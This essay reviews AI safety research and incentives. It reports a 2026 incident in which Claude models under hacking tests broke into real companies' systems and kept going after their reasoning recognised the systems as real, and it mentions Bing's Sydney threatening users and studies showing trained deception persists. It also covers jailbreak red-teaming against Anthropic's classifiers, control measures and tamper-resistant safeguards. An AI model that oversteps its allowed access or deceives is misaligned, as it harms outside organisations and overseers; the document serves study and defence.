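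Measurements of a particular model don't carry over to other models. Researchers can't download Anthropic's classifiers, so they can't learn how often those classifiers miss dangerous questions about pathogens by studying open models. Applying alignment findings to another model is also risky, because a model's behavior depends on its own training, and some behaviors may appear only in models more capable than any open one. The problem remains even when both models come from the same developer. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, but it scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

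Even with the weights, outsiders may lack the equipment for the most useful experiment. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what criminals might achieve. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organizations apart from the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks. They had to rely on OpenAI for the evidence, but their comments led it to improve the final procedure.

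### Leaks and theft

Developers have better reasons to limit access than fear of embarrassment. The worst outcome would be theft of the model's weights, but access that seems less risky can also leak information. An outsider can work out part of a model's design from its word probabilities and may be able to reconstruct some of its weights from its activations, as Charnock and colleagues explain. An evaluator might lose a list of a classifier's weaknesses, or accidentally carry trade secrets from one developer to another when evaluating models for both.

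Developers can let outsiders study a model's activations without releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could write their tests on a mock model, and the developer could then run them on the real one on its own servers. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on trade secrets, because developers regularly recruit from one another. That is plausible, but it's less reassuring about the weights, since every additional person with access gives a thief another target.

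These arrangements also take staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, and the developer's own safety researchers are likely to be the best able to do it.

### Tests that reached real organizations

Tests can cause damage. Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse and letting it attack simulated companies. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models got into real organizations' systems during such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

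SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* names the partner as Irregular and reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. In the most serious case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. The model took login details and got into a database of real records. It continued even though its written reasoning indicated that it had recognized the systems as real. Someone who saw only the break-in might have blamed only the faulty setup, but the reasoning suggests an alignment failure as well.

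Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed one of the four incidents. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, so an outside review helped uncover it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

Outside contractors aren't responsible for every test that goes wrong. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and UK AISI reported a separate incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. A developer that cut off its outside testers would still have the same problem in its own test environments. A security specialist quoted by SC Media recommends that testers block all network connections by default and log each one an agent attempts. These measures would protect other organizations no matter who runs the test, and outsiders could still study the model.

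### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

Outsiders who rely on ordinary accounts can lose those too. Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers' policies in March 2024 and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the research that finds jailbreaks, whatever its purpose. They knew of researchers who had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized other people's work. OpenAI often didn't enforce its rules, which helped researchers but left them unsure what would get them banned.

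A developer could also sue. American law allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer and over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. The paper's examples of legal trouble come from computer security and from *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. None involves a developer suing a safety researcher. Fear of a lawsuit may still affect research. The paper reports that some researchers choose milder topics or share their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with their research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

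Longpre and colleagues propose a two-part safe harbour for researchers. Developers would promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith, reports flaws promptly, leaves other people's data alone and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal when they do. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who counts as a researcher. The proposal rules out letting the developer alone judge good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time.

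Under the proposal, protection depends on what people did, not who they claim to be, so criminals could not gain it just by posing as researchers. People would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards in court, and a company's promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. It reminds applicants to its researcher credit programme that they must still follow its usage policies. At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers were still asking for such protections, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog on technology policy. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, complained there that AI had no settled rules for reporting flaws. For example, if a flaw affects a model that other companies have built into their products,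 it isn't clear whom the finder should tell.

A safe harbour would help people who look for jailbreaks in released models. It wouldn't turn off the classifiers for a biologist who wants to measure a model's knowledge of pathogens, or give anyone access to the model's activations. Researchers who need either kind of access would still depend on a developer to choose them, much as it chooses the trusted users who get its least restricted models.

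## How commercial incentives shape developers' research

A developer decides what its safety staff work on. The money and chips they use could otherwise go toward a better product, so the developer has reason to prefer mitigations that attract customers or prevent its own losses.

### Why developers stop too early

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decided to risk it. In a hypothetical example, an accident with a model would cost 2,000 in total, of which the developer would bear 200 in lawsuits and lost customers and other people would bear 1,800. Research that makes the accident one percentage point less likely would save the developer 2 on average, and society as a whole 20. A developer that cares only about profit would make the cheapest improvements first and stop once the next percentage point costs more than 2, although society would still gain from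 any improvement that costs less than 20.

Guest and colleagues suspect that developers keep more of AI's benefits than they bear of its risks, but they did not try to measure either. Developers' share of the risks could be well above a tenth, but it is unlikely to be the whole, because many victims have no dealings with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people who discover AI-generated sexual images of themselves. They aren't customers, so they can't punish the company by leaving.

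Developers may also invest too little in safety because their customers don't pay them for all of its benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this can happen in a modelled market where one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. If real markets work like this, too much of the safety work ends up with companies that can add a filter but can't change how the developer trained the model.

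Mitigations use chips that the developer could have used for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. His baseline assumes that safety gets 5%. He also cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. A safety team that wants more chips has to compete with both of the other uses, which is easier if its research also makes the next model better.

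Progress in reducing risk is harder to see than progress in usefulness. Guest and colleagues point out that a company learns quickly from users and benchmarks whether a model has become more useful, but a model that has become less dangerous may look the same. Managers may in any case prefer revenue this year to safety later, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues.

Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality. The distinction matters because even a developer without rivals would do too little about harm to strangers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a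 simplified race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also took account of their opponent's last move. A company with a board and lawyers may behave differently, but a developer in second place could plausibly reason the same way.

Better mitigation research would not necessarily end such a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace without a government, and this is easier if they bear some of society's losses. But both may race even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms possibly could.

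### The dangerous valley in numbers

The same hypothetical accident shows how research can leave society worse off. Suppose that releasing the model earns the developer 100. The developer's expected profit is 100 minus 200 times the probability of an accident, so it releases the model if that probability is below 0.5. The release benefits society only if the probability is below 0.05, since society bears the whole loss of 2,000.

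| Probability of an accident | Developer's expected profit | Social value of release | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 − 120 = −20 | 100 − 1,200 = −1,100 | holds the model back |
| 0.3 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 600 = −500 | releases it |
| 0.04 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 100 − 80 = 20 | releases it |

At a risk of 0.6, the developer keeps the model to itself and nobody is harmed. Research that halves the risk makes release profitable for the developer, but society then loses 500 on average. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Further research that lowers the risk to 0.04 would be worth 520 to society but only another 52 to the developer, so the developer won't do it if it costs 60.

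The example counts only the developer's earnings as a benefit. If customers gained another 500 from the model, society would break even at a risk of 0.3, so the valley is narrower for very useful models. The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk. In practice the developer has to guess, and it may release a model with a risk of 0.6 because it believes the risk is 0.3.

The harm would be the same if a foundation paid outsiders to do the research that reduced the risk from 0.6 to 0.3. Guest and colleagues, who wrote their paper for such funders, still think alignment research is well worth supporting if something else keeps partly safe models off the market. They suggest a licence that a regulator could refuse, or a promise by developers to give away profits above some very high level, which would make a risky release less tempting.

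### What developers chose to publish

If developers follow their commercial incentives, their safety research should concentrate on work that is also profitable. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 papers on building safer AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found the papers on the companies' websites and by searching for preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They chose the single best category for each paper from its title and abstract.

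| Research area | Papers | Aim | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | train models on people's judgements of their answers | no large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | explain what goes on inside a model | no large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | make models behave well on strange or hostile inputs | no large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | test for dangerous capabilities and tendencies | no large fall |
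| Power-seeking | 3 | measure and reduce attempts to gain resources or control | some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | get models to report what they believe | some growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | find ways of building AI that are safer from the start | continued neglect |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | build models with a known flaw in order to study it | continued neglect |
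| Multi-agent safety | 0 | prevent harm when AI systems interact | continued neglect |
| Control | 0 | keep a model harmless even if it is misaligned | some growth |

Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. The paper considers three incentives that might explain this pattern. Safety research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Human feedback does all three. It teaches a chatbot not to insult people or help them commit crimes, and makes it much better at working out what they want.

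Companies also have little commercial incentive to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given flaws such as deception. Doing so may alarm the public and give lawmakers evidence for new rules. If a similar flaw later causes an accident, a court may treat the research as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The incentive to work on multi-agent safety is weak because when systems from several companies interact badly, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no company gains much by preventing it. Safety by design is years away from use in any product, so it offers little commercial return in the near term.

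Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Most customers can't tell whether a developer understands how its model works internally, yet interpretability papers were the second-largest category. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial pressure does.

The count leaves out research that developers kept to themselves, which may be especially common in work on robustness. The search also missed some published research. Papers by a Google DeepMind team working on how AI systems interact fell outside it because of their titles or first authors, so the count of zero for multi-agent safety is too low. Looking at incentives helps fill these gaps, but the paper's account of those incentives is informed judgement, and others might judge them differently.

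### Research since 2024

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up to the earlier study. It reuses part of the earlier dataset and runs to March 2025. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, the researchers selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to sort them by topic, and divided credit for joint papers according to how many authors each institution had.

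Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. That agrees with the forecast that the largest categories would stay large. It provides little evidence about the small ones, because the study grouped papers differently.

Events have tested two of the other forecasts a little. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to study power-seeking more once models were capable of it. The break-ins of 2026 came close to meeting that condition, and Anthropic published a study of how its models behaved in four of them. This is the kind of research they predicted, though one study doesn't establish a trend. Their reason for expecting little work on multi-agent safety now looks weaker, because a single developer may run a swarm of agents and would have nobody else to blame. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,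 warned about AI that could lead a swarm capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI mentioned any of them, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The researchers partly blame commercial incentives, but universities have no chatbot to protect and neglected these subjects almost as badly, which suggests that something else matters more. The researchers' other explanation, that outsiders can't get data on how people use AI products, seems more convincing for the universities. Academic habits probably contribute too. *Bridging the Gap in the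 Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that papers on AI safety mainly study models, whoever writes them, while papers on AI ethics study the effects on people.

Commercial incentives show up more clearly in particular topics. In Strauss and colleagues' figures, accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, made up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers, while misinformation made up about a third as large a share. Customers complain when a model gives them wrong answers, but those who want to spread false stories have no reason to complain about a model that helps them. The numbers are small, with 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, so a few papers with different titles would change the ratios.

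Most of these subjects are not dangerous capabilities such as weapons or cyberattacks. But moderating and filtering what models produce is a direct safeguard, and only four papers in the database dealt with it. Developers rely heavily on classifiers to stop misuse, so they are presumably studying them without publishing the results.

The companies do better than the universities on some measures. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. Other researchers also cite company papers far more often. Including work on other topics, the five companies had about 120,000 citations and the six universities about 79,000, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers. The rest of the field may therefore also neglect subjects that developers neglect. But companies, especially Google DeepMind, appear to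 have published less in 2024 than in 2023, so published papers are becoming a poorer guide to what they study.

### Whether outside work only replaces company work

The gaps matter to outside funders, who don't want to pay for research that a developer would have done anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, generalizes this worry. It considers a company that divides its money between safety and capabilities. The company spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than another dollar spent on a stronger model. If an outsider does some of the commercially useful safety work for free, the company can do less of it and spend the savings on capabilities, so the total amount of safety work hardly changes.

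The author draws the same conclusion about company safety staff whose work has commercial value, since someone else would have done it. The argument doesn't apply to research with little commercial value. The author's examples are ambitious alignment ideas that may only become useful later, and ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

The argument works when the developer would have paid for the whole project. If a better refusal method costs 30 and is worth 50 to OpenAI, a foundation that pays for it has mostly saved OpenAI 30. But because of the externality, there are many projects a developer won't pay for alone. In the earlier example, the research that cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.04 costs 60 and is worth 52 to the developer. If outsiders do a third of it, the rest costs 40, so the developer has a reason to finish it, and society gains 520. That research could look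 exactly like the work a developer already does, so resemblance to company research is a poor test of whether outside work is wasted.

The post also gives no evidence of how much companies cut back when outsiders do more. Outside work may sometimes lead them to do more. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, but they thought developers would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Outside research can also reach every developer, whereas a company may keep its own safeguards secret. The author counts this reach against outside work, because it could save money for all the companies at once. But if a developer would otherwise have released a model with poor safeguards, the benefit could be much larger than the saving. The author also concedes that safety budgets are so small that the money freed for capabilities isn't very important.

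Some outside research is valuable because it is independent of developers. Delaney and colleagues note that a company has an incentive to design safety tests that its own models will pass. They therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support work on safety tests, no matter how much of it companies do themselves.

### The value of warning signs

More surprisingly, the post claims that successful safety work can undo itself. Visible failures frighten companies, governments and the public into spending more on safety, which makes failures rarer. People then relax, and spending falls again. An outsider who prevents a small incident may therefore also prevent the safety spending it would have prompted. The post says more warning signs would be good, and even suggests that companies should not yet install measures to control misaligned models, because models can't yet take over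 the world and those measures would hide the warnings.

The first part has some merit. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside them, and California went to court. Guest and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users. Microsoft could probably have prevented this with existing techniques, but Guest and colleagues thought it may have been better that it didn't, because the episode made people aware of alignment problems without doing much harm.

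This doesn't mean researchers should let incidents happen, because nobody can control how large they will be. The first clear sign that a model can help make a biological weapon might be an outbreak. Some failures may give no warning at all. The author acknowledges that a scheming model could behave well enough to keep everyone calm, in which case companies would take too few precautions. The advice on control also requires companies to know when their models are about to become dangerous enough to need it, because a company that waits too long can't correct the mistake. The author is very uncertain about when that will be and about how long the measures take to install.

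Model organisms and safety tests are a better way to raise the alarm, since researchers can show people a deceptive model without releasing it. They may persuade politicians less than a real break-in does. The post recommends paying advocates to explain real incidents to politicians, and the author offers to put donors in touch with some. Advocacy seems a reasonable use of money whether or not the thermostat works as described.

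### Sponsorship in medicine and tobacco

Other industries have a longer record of paying for research on their own products. Drug trials favour the drug more often when its maker pays for them. Without falsifying anything, the maker can compare the drug with a weak alternative, choose a flattering measure of success or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that helped them cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

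Delaney and colleagues worry that AI developers could design evaluations that look demanding but are easy to pass. They compare this to two more cases: Volkswagen's cars, which produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road, and accountants, who have sometimes been lenient with the companies that pay them to check the books.

The comparison with medicine holds best when a developer tests its own safeguards, because it decides what to measure and whether to publish, much as a drug company would without a regulator. Strauss and colleagues point out that the drug, car and aviation industries face independent testing and compulsory disclosure, and that AI has no equivalent. Sponsorship could therefore distort AI research more than medical research, and the distortion would be harder to detect. Independent doctors can run their own trial of a drug on sale, but outsiders usually can't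 repeat a developer's experiments on the inner workings of a closed model.

Tobacco is a weaker comparison because a cigarette company that found its product caused cancer had no safe cigarette to sell instead, whereas a developer that finds a flaw in a model can often fix it and sell a better one. Developers also talk openly about the danger. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Boston 25 News reports that the filing devotes 93 pages to risks, including threats to humanity. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so Anthropic's work on model organisms, which its researchers pioneered, is better evidence of candor. That work has shown that a model trained to deceive generally goes on deceiving after standard safety training. Anthropic published this result even though it was awkward for a company that sells models with such training.

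### Founders, courts and customers

Anthropic might do this because its founders care about more than profit. All three leading developers began partly as attempts to reduce the risks of AI. Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of the companies, attribute the companies' choice of research partly to a belief in catastrophic risk. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which research those values would lead developers to do, and because the values might weaken as more money is at stake.

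Anthropic's sale of shares will test how commercial incentives affect its safety research. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the company for giving public shareholders no voice in running it, which leaves them to trust its seven founders. This helps safety research in one way, since shareholders can't force the founders to cut an unprofitable project, but no outsider can force them to keep it either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. It has dropped a pledge to pause when its safeguards fall behind, and OpenAI failed to provide the computing power it promised its Superalignment team. Both companies probably have good intentions, but outsiders can't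 count on those to protect a particular line of research.

Liability would influence even a developer that doesn't care about harming others. In the invented example, a developer that had to bear more than about 333 of the 2,000 would no longer release the model at a risk of 0.3. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic expects that people could sue it over harm from its models. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it has a lot to lose. A large enough catastrophe would still cost more than any company could pay, and the company's loss would be capped at what it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance, on the theory that insurers would demand minimum mitigations before covering a developer. This would work only if insurers were willing to cover such risks and could judge the mitigations.

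Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but it can also discourage them from studying how accidents might happen, because their written findings could be used against them in a negligence claim. A company that fears such a claim may prefer not to build a model organism or study its logs closely. Outside researchers don't sell the model, so they have less reason to avoid this research.

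Customers provide a gentler incentive. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities help avoid disaster. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the blogger mhdempsey replied in effect that the market had already disproved this, because users, regulators and investors had not rewarded safety as its supporters hoped. Both may be right about different mitigations. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't invent figures or delete its files, but it gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen, and it may switch to another developer if the classifier keeps blocking its harmless requests.

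Ordinary customers can't demand protection from harms that nobody has studied. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic admitted the effects of regular use on mental health and social behavior "are not yet fully understood".

The 2026 incidents have probably strengthened all these incentives. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues that companies now see much more commercial value in safety and security than they did before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives each company a reason to share mitigations with its rivals, but also a reason to hope that others will pay to develop them.

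The new pressure mostly pushes developers to prevent another incident like the last one. A developer whose agents have broken into another company will spend more on sandboxes and monitoring, so a foundation that funds the same work is more likely to duplicate the developer's efforts than it was a year ago. The break-ins give the developer much less reason to pay for DNA screening or for safer alternatives to today's way of building AI, so outside money for those is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done.

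## Mitigations built by developers, by outsiders and jointly

Each group's incentives suggest which mitigations it would like to build, but not whether it can build them. The best evidence of what each group can build comes from a handful of mitigations whose inventors have explained in some detail how they work, what their drawbacks are and how well they withstood attacks.

### Anthropic's classifiers

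Anthropic uses classifiers to check what users ask some of its Claude models and what the models answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a field. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct answers in a row and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. If each answer has a 60% chance of coming through in full, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation understates the novice's chance because it treats the steps as independent, when a trick that works on one question often works on the next.

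The work starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes questions and answers for the items on the list. Other programs make these examples more varied by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains one classifier to score prompts and another to score answers, and mixes in harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything.

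The second classifier scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, updating the score with every token (a word or part of a word). It is trained to predict at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops Claude when the score passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, staff can add it to the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. One report seemed to succeed at first, but the fault lay in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, not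 in the classifiers themselves.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built one that needed less compute and used a longer list of harmless content. It blocked over 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic and took 23.7% more compute to run. But nobody had tried to break this version by hand. A related version covering more kinds of weapon did well against a sample of the earlier attacks, but those attacks weren't designed to beat it. So the good results against human attackers and the good results on compute and refusals came from different systems.

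### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks on a version acceptable to customers. In 695,000 attempts, the attackers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four were jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. These four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

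Anthropic changed the design in three ways. A single classifier now reads each answer together with the prompt, since the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. A first check that needs little compute selects which conversations go to the more compute-intensive classifier. This first check uses a probe on Claude's own activations, which adds almost no computation because Claude calculates them anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

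A dangerous conversation can begin in the same harmless way as a safe one, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where the probe's danger score is highest, so the probe can learn that the opening is harmless. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't cause the probe to flag the conversation.

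About 5.5% of traffic gets a high enough score from the probe to go on to the classifier. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
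|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large, at about 29-fold against the older design. The paper's 40-fold figure is relative to the version in the table that uses the most compute. The fall in refusals is less impressive than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with 2025's 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's newer implementation of the older design already refused only 0.073%.

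The evidence that the final design is harder to break is thin. If it were as weak as the older one, testers would have found between three and four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the design before it, they would have found one or none nearly half the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is a simplification, and more careful statistics would probably leave more doubt. Experts outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, after a lot of work with automated tools. In about 1,736 hours of testing on the final design, nobody got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

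Anthropic used versions of these classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It tested the final design on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025, scoring conversations without blocking them.

Outsiders could have done much of this work. Training a classifier on invented examples doesn't take a frontier developer's budget, and the prizes in the first test came to $95,000. Linear probes, the kind Anthropic uses, date to a 2016 paper by two academics, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. An outsider could estimate false refusals from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. But only Anthropic could attach a probe to Claude, count the refusals in Claude's own traffic and deploy the system.

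### Filtering what a model learns

Outsiders have gone further than developers in explaining how to filter training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, studied this with UK AISI and Oxford University. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model trained without material on dangerous biology still lacks that knowledge after someone downloads the weights and retrains them.

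Their filter has two stages. First, a program compares each document with a list of terms that a language model drew from 24,453 texts on dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a second check and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples, which keeps ordinary biology and removes documents that look dangerous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, and the whole filter ran in a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the list catches, more than 8% of the total.

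The team then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training one such model takes about 2 × 10²² operations, which the 80 chips that ran the filter could do in a week or two. The team used chips donated by a cloud company to develop the filter and a British academic supercomputer to attack the finished models, and it didn't need any developer's permission for this work.

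To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a second test in which the model doesn't see the choices together. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on the second test. On subjects other than biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

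The team then attacked the models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They think assembling good text to train on would be harder, since the WMDP tests and their documents cost over $200,000 to make.

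A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Adding a second type of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood the hardest test. The experiment also used small models without chatbot training and tested them on factual questions rather than on helping with a real project. It doesn't show whether filtering would work as well on a frontier model, which can infer things missing from its training data.

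The method also may not work against every danger. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. If they are right, filtering can help prevent the misuse of biology but will do little to stop an agent from breaking into a server on its own initiative.

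Because a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies, the developer of a closed model could keep the missing knowledge in a separate database and make it available only in trusted users' sessions. This could keep the model useful to vaccine researchers. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model, since the developer can't control what users supply.

It is hard to tell whether developers have adopted the method. Several, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering their data by the time *Deep Ignorance* appeared, but none had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filter worked. They may have already known everything in the paper or learned a good deal from it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers rely more on measures they apply after release because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably.

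The team also reported a method that failed. They had expected that training a model on false information about dangerous biology would protect it even better than leaving the subject out of its training data, partly because an Anthropic team had succeeded with a small version of the idea. At a larger scale, the method gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests. The team suspects that the false documents contradicted one another too much for the model to learn the false information.

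### Safeguards that resist retraining

Filtering requires training a new model, which rules out most university groups. A cheaper approach is to take an open-weight model that a company has already trained and try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Most of them worked at American universities or at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They used Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and computing power from the Center and publicly funded supercomputers.

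TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that suppresses dangerous knowledge. The researchers then simulate an attacker who retrains the model for 64 steps, look at how much the attacker would recover, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. They repeat this 750 times with a variety of simulated attackers. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimise

a × D(attack(θ)) + b × K(θ)

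Here D measures how badly the safeguard performs after an attack, averaged over the simulated attackers, and K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. The constants a (3 or 4) and b (1) set the balance between D and K.

The choice of reward, D, made a large difference. The researchers first rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, but it learned to disrupt only the first few steps. They then rewarded it for staying as unsure as possible about dangerous subjects, and this eventually worked throughout the attack.

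Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 attacks, many of a kind not used in training. Without protection, Llama scored 70.5% on questions related to biological weapons. After the attacks, the model with TAR scored 35.2% on average, while models with other safeguards scored at least 61%. For chemistry and computer security, TAR kept scores close to chance. But TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After an attack, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time with TAR and 73% with ordinary refusal training.

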